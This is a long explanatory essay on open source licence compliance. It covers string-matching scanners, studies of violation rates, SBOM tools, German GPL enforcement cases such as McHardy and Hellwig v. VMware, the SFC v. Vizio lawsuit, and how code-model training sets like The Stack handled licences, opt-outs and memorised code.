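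The tool gives more weight to long, rare strings. It divides a string's length by 5^(n−1), where n is the number of packages that contain the string, and adds the result to each of those packages' scores. A 40-character message found in only one package adds 40 points to that package's score. If two packages contain it, each gets 8 points, and if three do, each gets 1.6. "Out of memory" appears in 586 packages, so it adds almost nothing to any package's score. When one package has copied code wholesale from another, the tool instead credits the strings in that code to a single package.

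Hemel and colleagues tested the string method on ten programs whose contents they knew. On average it found 83% of the components, and 85% of its reports were correct. They also tried compressing a program together with a known library. If the combined file is much smaller than the two compressed separately, the program and library probably share code. This second method found fewer components (72%), but more of its reports were correct (91%). The string method has the advantage of showing engineers the matching text, so they can judge it themselves.

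The string method did worse on real products. Only 48% of its reports on a Vodafone device's firmware were correct, and 68% of its reports on an Asus router's firmware, although the 18 highest-scoring results for the Vodafone device were all correct. Nobody outside the manufacturers had a full list of what the firmware contained, so the team couldn't measure how much the tool had missed.

Encryption can block the search entirely, and Hemel and colleagues found it very common in Linux-based televisions. It may be becoming less of an obstacle. *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (Gingerich, November 2026) describes a growing number of reports of people getting into their own locked devices, nearly always with help from a language model.

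### How common are violations?

There is no good estimate of the violation rate for devices. By 2011, gpl-violations.org had enforced compliance on more than 150 products and resolved problems with over a hundred others, but it looked at those products because someone suspected a violation, so they are not a representative sample. Phone apps are easier to sample because a researcher can download them in bulk.

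An early survey by OpenLogic, a company that sold scanning services, reported 71% non-compliance. Linux Pro Magazine's *OpenLogic Research Finds Mobile Apps Fail to Comply with OSS Licenses* shows that the company scanned 635 apps but based the percentage only on those in which it found the licences it was checking. At most 68 apps had these licences, so the violators made up less than 8% of the sample.

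In 2017, Duan, Bijlani and colleagues published a much larger study, *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*. They built a tool called OSSPolice and first tested it on apps with public source code. For components written in C or C++, 82% of its matches were correct and it found 87% of the known uses, although the paper's introduction swaps these two figures. On the same test, 75% of the Binary Analysis Tool's matches were correct and it found 61% of the known uses.

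The team then raised the matching thresholds to avoid false accusations and ran OSSPolice on 1.6 million free apps from Google's Play Store. It flagged about 40,000 apps (2.5%) for containing C or C++ code under the GPL or Affero GPL, and about 2,000 more for Java code. It found clear signs of published source code for only 55 of the flagged apps.

These are potential violations, and most involve one program, MuPDF, a document viewer found in 34,055 apps. Its owner also sells commercial licences, and Adobe's customers can use the program under Adobe's licence without publishing any source code. The owner told the team that even identifying its legitimate users was difficult, but it sent back a list of app developers who were not its customers.

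The team also asked ten developers of flagged apps for their source code, and none had supplied it when the paper went to press. One had advertised its app as GPL software but pointed the researchers to the code of a different app, which it called "99%" similar. Ten is a small sample, but the replies suggest that the commercial licences don't account for all the flagged apps. The developers of FFmpeg, a video program found in thousands of the apps, were interested in the list but said they lacked the resources to enforce their licence.

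The latest large set of industry figures comes from Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026). The company audited 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 and found licence conflicts in 68%, up from 56% in the previous report. It detected no licence in 8% of components.

Black Duck sells these audits, and its sample includes only companies that had a reason to order one. Its count of conflicts also includes more than violations. A conflict can mean that a component's licence doesn't fit the way the company plans to distribute its product, or just that two components have incompatible licences. Without conflicts between components, the figure falls to 59%. Some of the increase may reflect larger products rather than greater carelessness, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. An average application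 now has 1,180 components, which makes about 695,000 pairs.

### Passing the results along

Different scanners might report the same licence under different names, such as "GPLv2" and "GNU GPL 2". SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, solves this by giving each common licence a standard identifier, such as GPL-2.0-only or MIT. Programmers can also put these identifiers in the headers of source files.

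SPDX is also a format for a software bill of materials, usually shortened to SBOM. This is a machine-readable list of a product's components, normally with their versions and licences. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, does much the same job. In one entry from a face-recognition project, the component is facenet-pytorch, the version is 2.5.3 and the licence is MIT. (SPDX has since added profiles for datasets and AI models.)

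Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular software projects in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions of the tools a year later. The tools identified package licences correctly less than 20% of the time. They also disagreed about which packages a project contained, with average agreement between 8% and 13% depending on the programming language. The main problems remained in the newer versions.

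*Beyond Compliance* (2026) attributes much of the missing licence information in GitHub's SBOMs to the many projects that accept a range of versions of a component. When an SBOM doesn't give a component's exact version, the licence is usually missing too. Reading the licence text in the component's own files would avoid some of these gaps, but takes longer than looking up a package's name and version.

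OpenChain, another Linux Foundation project, deals with the people who use the tools. Its specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5230, in 2020. To conform, a company must write an open source policy, assign named roles to trained staff, keep a bill of materials for each product, prepare the notices and source code that licences require, and answer questions from outsiders. A company can certify itself, and certification shows that it has a process, which is weaker evidence of compliance than a source release that builds.

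### Why companies started scanning

Licence enforcement gave companies one reason to scan. The Frankfurt court had held D-Link liable for code its parent company supplied, so a firm that put its brand on someone else's device had good reason to demand a component list in the purchase contract. OpenChain simplifies this demand by letting the customer ask for conformance to a published standard, but the supplier may still be unable to provide the information. OSADL's *How to comply with Open Source licenses?* describes a problem in a customer's code that dated back 15 years, and notes that some companies in a supply chain may no longer exist.

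Acquisitions gave companies another reason to check licences, because a buyer doesn't want to pay for software it may have to rewrite or publish. Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Risk in M&A by the Numbers* (2025) reported licence conflicts in 85% of the deals the company had audited. Its 2026 data covers 197 deals.

Security rules probably did the most to make component lists routine. A company that knows which version of each program it ships can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its products. US policy began promoting SBOMs for this purpose in 2021, and Gingerich pointed out that the same list helps manufacturers comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 90% of 341 organisations were using SBOMs or planning to. But the minimum contents that the US government published in 2021 did not include a licence, so a list can meet a security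 team's needs without recording the terms an author set.

### What the tools cannot find

Scanners find text and patterns that survive copying. They can't determine whether a company's own code is a derivative work of the GPL program it runs with, since that is a legal question. Hemel and colleagues note that their tool also can't check a product's packaging for a written offer of source code or detect whether a company has bought a separate licence. Gingerich considers the derivative-work question a smaller practical problem than its reputation suggests. He said companies had spent a lot of time and money on it, while the Conservancy's bigger problem was getting complete source code for programs that were plainly under the GPL.

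Rewritten code is a more serious gap. OSSPolice can handle the automatic renaming that Android developers commonly use, because many strings and some of the code's structure survive it, but its designers assumed that nobody was deliberately hiding the copying. If a programmer rewrites both the strings and the structure, little remains to match. Black Duck warns of a similar problem with AI coding assistants, whose output may resemble GPL code without any sign of its origin. A trained model has no file system to unpack and no list of source strings, so testing one requires different methods.

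Even after software matches a piece of code, someone usually has to read a notice to learn the licence terms. Compiled programs rarely contain their full licences, so an engineer who finds BusyBox in a television has to read the terms in BusyBox's public source code. Notices are sometimes removed or changed when code is copied. *A Study of Potential Code Borrowing and License Violations in Java Projects* (2020) describes earlier research by Wu and colleagues, who found packages containing identical files with different licences in their headers. A text scanner reports the licence in the header of whichever file it scans. A fingerprint computed without the header can show that two files contain the same code, but someone still has to find out who wrote it first and on what terms.

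## 2012 to 2026: who may enforce the licence, and for what purpose

After an engineer finds Linux in a television and the authors' names in the public source code, someone still has to enforce the licence. The Linux kernel has thousands of authors, but few have gone to court, and for a long time those who did mainly wanted companies to follow the licence. In the 2010s, critics accused one of them of enforcing it for profit, and another could not prove to a court which code was his. A charity then sued as a customer instead of as a copyright holder.

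### Patrick McHardy's penalty contracts

Patrick McHardy was a leading developer of netfilter, the firewall software over which Welte had sued Sitecom. He sent warning letters to companies that sold Linux products in Germany without following the GPL. Each letter asked the company to sign a declaration promising to stop violating the licence and to pay him a penalty if it did so again.

Welte had asked for declarations too, because German law gives authors little choice. Under the case law of the Federal Supreme Court, a company that has infringed once can remove the danger of a repeat only by declaring that it will pay a penalty if it infringes again. An author who wants money will prefer a declaration to an injunction, because the author receives the penalty for breaking a declaration, whereas fines for breaking an injunction go to the state.

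Von Welser's *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* describes how these promises could build up. He represented Geniatech, a company that fought McHardy, so this is an opponent's account.

The first letter names one clear violation that the company can easily correct, such as a missing licence text. The company corrects it and signs a declaration promising not to repeat it, often without much thought, because the declaration sets no penalty amount. The author decides the amount later, and a court can review it. A second letter reports another violation. Since the first promise evidently did not prevent a repeat, the company has to sign a new one with a minimum penalty. After that come claims for many violations at once, some of them obscure. The author might object that the written offer of source code does not state that it is valid for three years, or that the company was slow to answer a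 request to send the code by post. Demands for five-figure euro sums per violation were not rare.

The contract also meant that McHardy no longer had to prove infringement of his own copyright. Companies typically promised not to distribute the Linux kernel, which is mostly other people's work, in breach of the GPL. Once a company had signed, he could claim a contractual penalty for a breach involving code he had no part in writing.

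Nobody outside these settlements knows how much McHardy collected. CMS's *McHardy withdraws injunction request* reports the defence's claim that he pursued at least 38 companies and demanded €1.8 million in one case. CMS also mentions a belief that he had already received more than €2 million. McHardy gave the court a sworn statement on the subject, but the judges did not rule on it.

German procedure suited this method. Regional courts often grant preliminary injunctions without hearing the other side, and an injunction stays in force while the company contests it. If the software is available for download, the author can choose almost any copyright court in the country. He can also withdraw his request at any time, even on appeal, which cancels the earlier judgment and stops the higher court from setting a precedent against him. Courts leave the parties' names out of published decisions,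 so a company that receives a letter has trouble finding out what happened in earlier cases.

### Why the Geniatech case collapsed

After receiving its letter, Geniatech brought its products into line with the GPL but refused to sign or pay. McHardy declared its licence terminated and applied to the Regional Court of Cologne. The court granted an injunction in August 2017 without hearing Geniatech, and confirmed it in October after a hearing. But it rejected the termination, which conflicted with the Munich court's view in the Sitecom case that a violator can regain the licence by complying.

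Geniatech appealed. At the hearing on 7 March 2018, the presiding judge of the Higher Regional Court explained why McHardy had not shown that he was entitled to sue, and McHardy's lawyer withdrew the application.

The judges mainly doubted McHardy's claim to be a joint author of the kernel. German law distinguishes joint authors, who create a work together and can enforce copyright in all of it, from adapters, who change an existing work and can enforce copyright only in their own changes. Linus Torvalds had written the first version of the kernel alone, and more than a hundred released versions contained none of McHardy's code. McHardy's claim to joint authorship of netfilter had a similar weakness, because that project began in 1999 and he joined in 2004.

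That left his own changes. McHardy said he had written about 50,000 lines over the years and submitted a CD of changelogs, the lists of changes that accompany new versions. The court wanted to know which parts of netfilter he had changed and how, whether those changes were original enough for copyright, and whether Geniatech's products contained them. Bug fixes and tidying do not qualify for copyright, and a total line count does not distinguish them from original work. His place on netfilter's core team did not prove that he owned any particular code either.

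The judges added that his conduct might be an abuse of law if he was running a business that profited from compliance mistakes. They did not have to decide this, and they gave no judgment because he withdrew. CMS pointed out that he could still bring a full lawsuit with better evidence.

Before Geniatech resisted, a contributor with a small share of the kernel could threaten sales of every product that contained it. A large training set has far more authors than the kernel. If an AI developer needed a licence from all of them, any one could demand a high price for not suing, and removing that person's work from a trained model is much harder than correcting the leaflet packed with a router.

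### The Principles and the promises of a second chance

The Software Freedom Conservancy had tried to work with McHardy. In *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*, Bradley Kühn (also spelled Kuhn) and Sandler (2016) write that he stopped answering its messages after a promising discussion in mid-2014. They write that the Conservancy waited two years before criticising him publicly, and that it was the first organisation to do so.

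In 2015 the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation put the customs of GPL enforcement in writing as the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement, partly because they had discovered people enforcing the GPL in ways that broke with those customs. The Principles make compliance the main goal and lawsuits a last resort. Enforcers may ask for money but must never put financial gain first, and they must not accept payment to overlook a violation. The netfilter team endorsed the Principles and suspended McHardy from its work. He did not endorse them, and nobody could make him, because they are a code of conduct and he needed no one's approval to enforce his own copyright.

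In October 2017 a large group of kernel developers signed the Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement, which changed the licence terms for their own code. The kernel is under version 2 of the GPL, but the signers added version 3's two ways of regaining a lost licence. They kept version 2's stricter rule for cases where they are defending themselves against a company that attacked first.

Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM made a similar promise the following month for code they owned and had licensed under version 2 of the GPL or its companion for software libraries, the Lesser GPL (LGPL). Red Hat later promoted the promise as the GPL Cooperation Commitment, and about 40 companies had joined by the end of 2018. Their support mattered because companies own the copyright in much of the kernel code their employees write.

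A cure period would have defeated McHardy's method from his first letter, because a company that corrects its mistake within 30 days gets its permission back and has little reason to sign anything. But each promise to allow a cure period binds only the person or company that makes it, so these promises did not stop McHardy.

His former colleagues on the netfilter core team sued him in 2020 and announced a settlement in January 2022, according to an update to Kühn and Sandler's post. The settlement requires a majority vote of the active core team for any enforcement, and it also covers penalties under contracts that companies had already signed. The team could do this because it was small and its members were known. People whose web pages end up in the same training set usually don't know one another, and they have no team that could agree on rules or hold a vote.

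### Does restraint weaken deterrence?

Kühn and Sandler acknowledge that some critics think the Conservancy is "too nice" because it does not try to get as much money as it can and then asks the public for donations. Its settlements usually did not cover even the staff costs of enforcement, and by mid-2016 it had received no enforcement income since its 2012 financial year.

Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose compliance costs a company €10,000, whether it complies before selling a product or after a complaint, and one violator in ten receives a complaint. With no penalty, waiting costs an average of €1,000, so a company that cares only about money will wait. The penalty would have to be €90,000 for waiting to cost as much on average as complying at the start. If first-time violators get a penalty-free period to cure, waiting still costs them an average of €1,000. These figures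 are invented, but the chance of a complaint getting a result was probably low, given the Conservancy's long backlog.

McHardy's letters may well have improved compliance. Geniatech corrected its products promptly, and von Welser writes that most companies had started building better procedures by the time the larger claims arrived. But an enforcer who earns money from each violation gains when violations continue. Von Welser considers it a sign of abuse if an enforcer raises only one of several known problems in the first letter and holds back the rest until the company has promised to pay for them.

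Kühn and Sandler propose enforcing through a charity, which has to publish its accounts and cannot pass the proceeds to an individual. This deals with the motive for abuse, but it does not make waiting more expensive. The Principles do allow financial penalties, so the disagreement is partly about how large they should be and who should receive them.

### Hellwig v. VMware: proving who wrote what

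The Conservancy also chose to fund a German lawsuit, which failed for much the same reason as McHardy's. Christoph Hellwig, a prolific kernel developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in March 2015. VMware's ESXi lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. Its proprietary core, vmkernel, worked with a component, vmklinux, that contained Linux code and let ESXi use device drivers written for Linux.

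VMware published the source code of vmklinux but not of vmkernel. Hellwig argued that the two were so closely connected that they formed a single work based on Linux, which would also put vmkernel under the GPL. Lawyers had argued about this kind of combination for years, and many people hoped the court would settle it.

In July 2016 the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim without reaching that question, because Hellwig had not shown that VMware was using code in which he held rights. Since other people had written the kernel before him, he had to prove his rights as an adapter. An adapter has to identify his changes, show that they are original enough for copyright, and find them in the defendant's product. Von Welser cites the Hamburg judgment as authority for requiring this proof, which the Cologne judges later found missing from McHardy's case.

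Hellwig relied heavily on the kernel's public version history, which developers keep in a system called Git. Git stores each accepted change with a date and an author's name and can show who last changed each line of a file, so programmers routinely use it to check who wrote what. But the judges did not think it was their job to search the repository for Hellwig's contributions. They expected him to identify the relevant code in his written case, explain what he had added to the earlier version and why it deserved protection, and match it to VMware's code.

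Git's version history can show a developer's name beside code he didn't write. Suppose someone wrote a 200-line function in 2006, and two years later Hellwig moved it to another file, renamed its variables and rewrote the 15 lines that handle errors. Git might now show his name beside all 200 lines, although he could claim at most 15 of them, and those might be too routine for copyright. If another developer rewrote ten of the 15 before VMware took its copy, only five of Hellwig's lines would remain in that copy. The main repository is even less help with older code, because it begins in April 2005 and its first entry puts everything already in the kernel under Torvalds's name.

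The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Hellwig's appeal in February 2019, again because he had not proved his rights in the code, and he did not pursue the case further. VMware announced that it would remove vmklinux from its product, which would end the use Hellwig complained of but would not give anyone the source code of vmkernel.

The Frankfurt court had been much easier to satisfy in the D-Link case, but there Welte was enforcing rights in three distinct components, each with one or two named authors. Hellwig and McHardy had contributed to files that other people had started and kept changing.

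This difference matters more for training data than the size of the collection does. A novelist whose book is one of millions in a dataset is closer to Welte's position. Her name is on the title page and a novel is plainly original, so her main difficulty is proving that the developer copied it. A programmer who has sent fifty small changes to a shared project, or someone who has edited hundreds of encyclopedia articles, has to prove authorship and originality as well as copying. Even a complete and accurate record of who changed what may not be enough for these contributors. They would do better to have one owner for the whole project, as the Free Software Foundation arranged for its own programs, or at least to document their original work while they still remember it.

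### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio: a buyer's claim

A buyer who sues over a broken promise does not have to prove authorship. The Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television in 2018, found Linux and other GPL programs in it, and asked for the source code. Kühn (2026) writes in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that Vizio's televisions include more than a dozen packages under the GPL or LGPL, and that Vizio failed to provide the complete source code or the scripts that control compilation and installation.

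In October 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued in a California state court for breach of contract. It asked for the source code and, according to its case history, sought no money. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases on these licences (DLA Piper, 2026). In France, a customer won a dispute over missing GPL source code in 2009, but that customer had its own contract with the supplier.

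The Conservancy first has to show that the GPL is a contract as well as a permission. Courts usually enforce a promise only if each side gives something in exchange. Mitchell (2021), in *SFC v Vizio Complaint*, explains how the complaint applies this rule to the GPL. The program's authors give the company a licence to copy and change the program, and the company agrees in return to pass on the source code.

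The buyer must then be entitled to enforce a promise the company made to somebody else. California law allows this for a third-party beneficiary, someone the contract was meant to benefit. Benefiting people like her must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, not just a result of it, and letting her sue must fit the contract's aims and what the parties could reasonably expect.

Software Freedom Conservancy argued in a court filing that the GPL's plain language meets this test. The preamble to version 2 gives that argument some support, since it states that distributors must make sure that recipients "receive or can get the source code". Vizio (2025) describes the GPL and LGPL as copyright licences and the Conservancy as only a "purported" beneficiary. The GNU Project's FAQ gives Vizio's position some support, because it has long described enforcement as a matter for the copyright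 holders.

### The argument over federal preemption

Vizio first tried to have the case treated as a copyright claim. Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state-law claim that merely repeats a right copyright already gives, and only federal courts can decide copyright claims, so Vizio moved the lawsuit to federal court. The judge there sent it back in May 2022 because the claim had an "extra element" beyond copyright. Copyright lets an author forbid copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a duty to supply the code has to come from a promise.

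This ruling did not bind the state court, where Vizio argued again that copyright law preempted the contract claim. The judge rejected that argument in December 2023, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports, and also refused to decide the case for Vizio without a trial.

The promise that survived, to hand over source code, adds a duty that copyright law does not contain. By the same logic, an AI developer's promise to publish its training inputs might survive, while a promise not to copy an author's work for training looks much more like a copyright claim restated as a contract claim. Programmers have since tried contract claims over the coding assistant Copilot.

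A buyer's right to sue would help most where a product mixes the work of many authors. One customer could ask for the source code of a dozen packages without finding any of the contributors or working out who wrote which line. But the customer of an AI service may have no promise to enforce. Vizio needed permission to ship copies of Linux, whereas an AI developer may argue that fair use allows it to train without a licence. If that argument is right, the developer need not have accepted the licence or promised anything under it.

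### What remains for trial

The state court has not decided whether people who buy televisions are beneficiaries of the GPL. In a later order, Orange County Superior Court (2024) referred to its earlier finding that the licences' language was "not so certain so as to preclude other interpretations", and said the Conservancy had offered no further evidence to resolve the point.

The Conservancy also argued more directly that it had its own contract with Vizio. It says that a menu on Vizio's televisions offered the source code on request and that a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. If so, the two sides made a contract regardless of what the kernel's authors intended. Vizio objected in August 2025 that the Conservancy was trying to change its entire theory of the case as the trial approached. Judge Sandy Leal seemed to favour the Conservancy at first, and on 4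 December 2025 she issued a tentative ruling that Vizio had a duty to provide the source code, according to FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026).

On 23 December she ruled for Vizio on a narrower question. A manufacturer can design a device to reject modified software, for example by checking for the manufacturer's digital signature. The judge decided that version 2 of the GPL requires a company to share code so that others can use and change it, but does not require it to let them reinstall the changed code or to keep the device working afterwards. Version 3 does require installation information for consumer products, but the kernel is still under version 2.

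Software Freedom Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that a modified television must keep working. It said it would continue to argue for the installation scripts, which version 2 expressly includes in the source code. The distinction is fair, but the ruling could still limit what buyers gain. According to the Conservancy's case page, the lawsuit is meant to help them install their changes on their own devices, and scripts are of little use on a television that won't run the modified software. People who obtained an AI model's training inputs could have a similar problem, since few could afford to retrain the model.

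In February 2026 the judge sent the remaining claims to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the third-party claim depends partly on disputed evidence about the licence's intent and scope. On the direct-offer claim, the two sides disagree about who made the request and when it reached Vizio. The Conservancy must also show that the breach harmed it, which may be difficult for a charity that isn't asking for money, although the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

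The trial had been due to start in January, but an older case needed more time and took priority. *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) reported on 11 June 2026 that the new dates were 10 to 19 August. It is unclear whether the trial went ahead then. The Conservancy's case page lists the lawsuit as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026", but its last recorded update was on 27 February.

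## From 2021: code assistants and the first opt-outs from a training set

In June 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where millions of programmers keep their code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had trained Codex, the model behind Copilot, on public GitHub repositories. For the research version of Codex, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million repositories but did not release the files or disclose their licences, as Kocetkov, Li and colleagues note in *The Stack* (2022).

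Users soon got Copilot to reproduce other people's work. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, cite two cases. In one, Copilot produced a matrix routine without the author's notice. In the other, it produced a well-known shortcut for calculating inverse square roots and attached the wrong author and the wrong licence. (Some programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022.)

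### The argument over Copilot

The Free Software Foundation objected that programmers could use Copilot only with proprietary software. It treated the copyright questions as open, and in July 2021 it offered to pay for papers on them. The Software Freedom Conservancy was more confrontational. In February 2022 Kuhn asked why Microsoft hadn't trained Copilot on the source code of Windows and Office if it thought it could train on any code. That June the Conservancy stopped using GitHub for its own projects and urged others to leave too.

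Some critics argued that a model is a derivative work of its training material, so the model and its output must follow the licences of that material. Kocetkov and colleagues, citing Kuhn, write that copyleft advocates made this argument most forcefully. But GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, had said when Copilot came out that training on public data is fair use, and OpenAI argued the same. Al-Kaswan and Izadi reply that this defence sometimes wrongly assumes that models don't reproduce their training data. They add that even if the defence covers training, it might not cover verbatim output.

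In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a programmer posting as mjbommar took the opposite position to its extreme. He trained a tiny model to memorise the source code of Linux 1.0 and released it under the permissive MIT licence, although he considered it only a compressed copy of a GPL program. If training always removed a licence's conditions, anyone could use a model like this to turn GPL code into MIT code. The model doesn't show how much GPL code an ordinary assistant can reproduce.

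By March 2026, as its request to Anthropic showed, the Free Software Foundation wanted developers to share their models, not to stop training them.

### How The Stack selected its code

In October 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a public collection of source code for training models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the Stack datasets the most influential resource for training code models. BigCode wanted programmers to decide whether developers could train models on their code, and it began with the licences the programmers had already chosen.

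Kocetkov and colleagues started with a list of 221 million GitHub repositories and managed to download 137 million of them. The owners of 26.4 million had set a licence through GitHub's website. For the rest, the team ran a licence detector, which looks for licence files and gives each possible match a confidence score. It found no licence in more than 80% of repositories. The team counted a repository as permissive only if the highest-scoring match for every possible licence file in it was a permissive licence.

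The same file often appears in several repositories, and the team included it if at least one of them had a permissive licence. This rule reasonably keeps an MIT file that someone has copied into a GPL project, since the MIT licence allows such copying. But it also lets in a GPL file wrongly copied into an MIT project, as the team acknowledged. If a stranger had pasted the GPL parser from the earlier example into an MIT repository, The Stack could have included it as permissive code.

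The team left out GPL code because the copyleft community had objected to its use. But the first version included some code under weaker copyleft licences such as the LGPL, which the team had mistaken for permissive ones. The team removed this code after someone pointed out the mistake.

Leaving out all other code removed most of the data and produced a weaker model. In the 30 programming languages the team first released, only 3.1 of 29.6 terabytes came under permissive licences. The team trained small models on the Python code and gave them 164 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. After the team removed near-duplicate files, the model trained on permissive code solved 37% of the problems and the model trained on all the code solved 44%. A Codex model of similar size had solved 36%. So in 2022 a developer could match a commercial lab's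 small model without using copyleft code, but could get better results by ignoring licences.

The Stack v2, which Lozhkov, Li and colleagues describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), took most of its code from the Software Heritage archive. For the 97% of repositories with no recorded licence, the team ran ScanCode on the licence and README files, then applied the result to all the files in the same part of the repository.

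Version 2 also dropped an important safeguard by including files for which the team had found no licence. Copyright law normally reserves all rights in such files, so their authors had given less permission than a GPL author gives. Yet the team left out GPL files, partly because it was unsure what the copyleft community wanted. It included unlicensed files unless their owners objected, so the opt-out was the only form of consent for that code.

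### Who opted out

In November 2022 BigCode released "Am I in The Stack", a tool that lets programmers enter a GitHub username and see which of that user's repositories are in the dataset. At first, anyone who wanted to opt out had to fill in a form and confirm their identity in a private repository, and BigCode staff checked each request by hand. Later, someone already logged in to GitHub could opt out in two clicks, and software checked that the username matched. BigCode promised to leave opted-out code out of future versions and planned to release an update about every three months.

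*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, which it released in May 2023. For version 2 of the dataset, BigCode accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023 and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These repositories contained 22,066 files, or about one in every 30,000 in the dataset. By comparison, BigCode had downloaded 137 million repositories for version 1.

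Developers who didn't opt out had not necessarily agreed to the use of their code, because BigCode publicised the tool on social media and some may never have heard of it. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But they came from organisations and events already interested in data governance, so they may not be typical. Some of the people who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked for permission first, and others thought it unfair to use their code without paying them.

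The opt-out was also available only to a repository's owner, who may not have written all the code in it. People who had contributed to someone else's project couldn't opt out their contributions. Authors also couldn't opt out copies of their code in other people's repositories, even though open source licences encourage such copying. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the problem with copies.

Deduplication made this problem worse. Version 2's software kept only one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring the repository with the most stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity. If a popular project had copied the parser, the dataset might contain only that project's copy, and the original author's opt-out would not remove it.

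### Copies and models that already exist

By 3 May 2023, users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. The terms of use require them to switch to the newest usable version, which leaves out the code of people who have since opted out. But BigCode doesn't control the copies users have already downloaded, so removing the code from them depends on users following the terms.

An opt-out does even less about a finished model. StarCoder came out in May 2023. If a programmer had opted out the next month, BigCode could have left her code out of version 2 of its dataset and out of its next model, but it had no reliable way to remove the code from StarCoder's weights. Her request also doesn't bind a company that collects the code directly from GitHub.

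### Permissive code still needs a notice

Choosing permissive licences avoids the GPL's duty to share source code, but usually not the duty to keep the author's notice. The Stack contains code under the MIT and Apache licences, which both require notices. This makes BigCode's own explanation confusing, because Hughes and colleagues write that the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, as it could not guarantee that a model would credit its sources.

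The dataset can meet this requirement because its files include the notices and its terms of use require users to follow each licence. The problem arises when a model reproduces a recognisable piece of MIT-licensed code without the notice. The privacy filter that BigCode ran before training may add to the problem because it masks names and email addresses, both of which a copyright notice may contain.

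One answer would be to credit everyone whose work is in the training data. In 2024, Michael Weinberg considered this for models trained on billions of web pages or images. He imagined a credits file with three billion lines and doubted that it would satisfy many authors. Ordinary software already has this problem, and he mentions an attribution document of 15,385 pages. When he updated his printer, the update tool displayed a long list of notices, and he could see only the last name on his screen, Ty Coon, a made-up person in the GPL's sample text.

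BigCode instead tried to credit the source of particular outputs. It released a search tool with its first model, SantaCoder, in December 2022 and a similar one with StarCoder. Users can paste in generated code and quickly check whether it appears in the training data. A full-text search then finds the likely source files, with their authors and licences. BigCode can offer this because it knows what it trained on. But users have to run the search themselves, and a match shows where BigCode found the code, which may not be where the author first published it.

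### Copyleft code in supposedly permissive datasets

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, listed 53 language models trained on whole code files and examined the datasets that were public. They compared 514 million files with a collection of code from projects under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL and found 38 million exact duplicates (7%). Every dataset they examined had some.

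This figure could be too high or too low. A GPL project may legally include an MIT file, so a match with a GPL project doesn't prove that the file was originally under the GPL. But an exact comparison misses any file that someone has changed even slightly. The comments at the top of files are better evidence. Of the 171 million such comments that the team examined, 16 million (9%) contained a strong copyleft licence, and another 11 million discouraged copying without naming a licence. Dataset builders could have found many of these files by reading their first few lines.

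Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for the original source of files in The Stack v2. They used World of Code, a database that covers the history of nearly all public open source projects, and treated the project with the earliest recorded copy as the source. About 90 million of the dataset's 583 million files appeared in more than one project. For 67% of those, The Stack listed a project other than the one with the earliest copy.

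The mistake often made no difference because both projects had the same kind of licence. But about 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the dataset, came from projects with restrictive licences, although The Stack listed them as permissive or unlicensed. The estimate relies on each project's overall licence, and individual files may have different terms. Even so, it suggests that filtering by licence removed most copyleft code but left millions of files whose authors had not agreed to permissive terms.

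### How often models reproduce licensed code

*CodeIPPrompt*, published in 2023, gave models the openings of functions from licensed projects and compared their output with the original code. All the models tested, open and commercial, reproduced some licensed code. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, objected that this was the wrong test because open source licences allow copying. They asked instead whether a model that copies code also gives the right licence.

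The researchers first needed to distinguish copying from coincidence. They took a model with public training data and picked 10,000 Python functions it had trained on, along with others it had not. For each function, they gave the model everything except the body and asked it to write the body. Comparing the two groups let them set a level of similarity that the model was unlikely to reach unless it had trained on the function.

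Using this standard, they tested 14 models. Even among the best-performing models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing open source code. At those rates, a model that wrote 1,000 functions would produce about 9 to 20 such functions. Most of the models gave no licence information for copyleft code, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to give it correctly. These figures come from a benchmark, so they are not an estimate of how often copying happens in everyday work, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

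A model can also reproduce a licence notice without the code it belongs to. Katzy and colleagues describe earlier research in which code models repeated licence information from memory more often than anything else. The same few licence texts appear at the top of a huge number of files, so a model can easily learn to write one without learning which code it covers. This may explain why Copilot attached the wrong licence to the inverse square root code.

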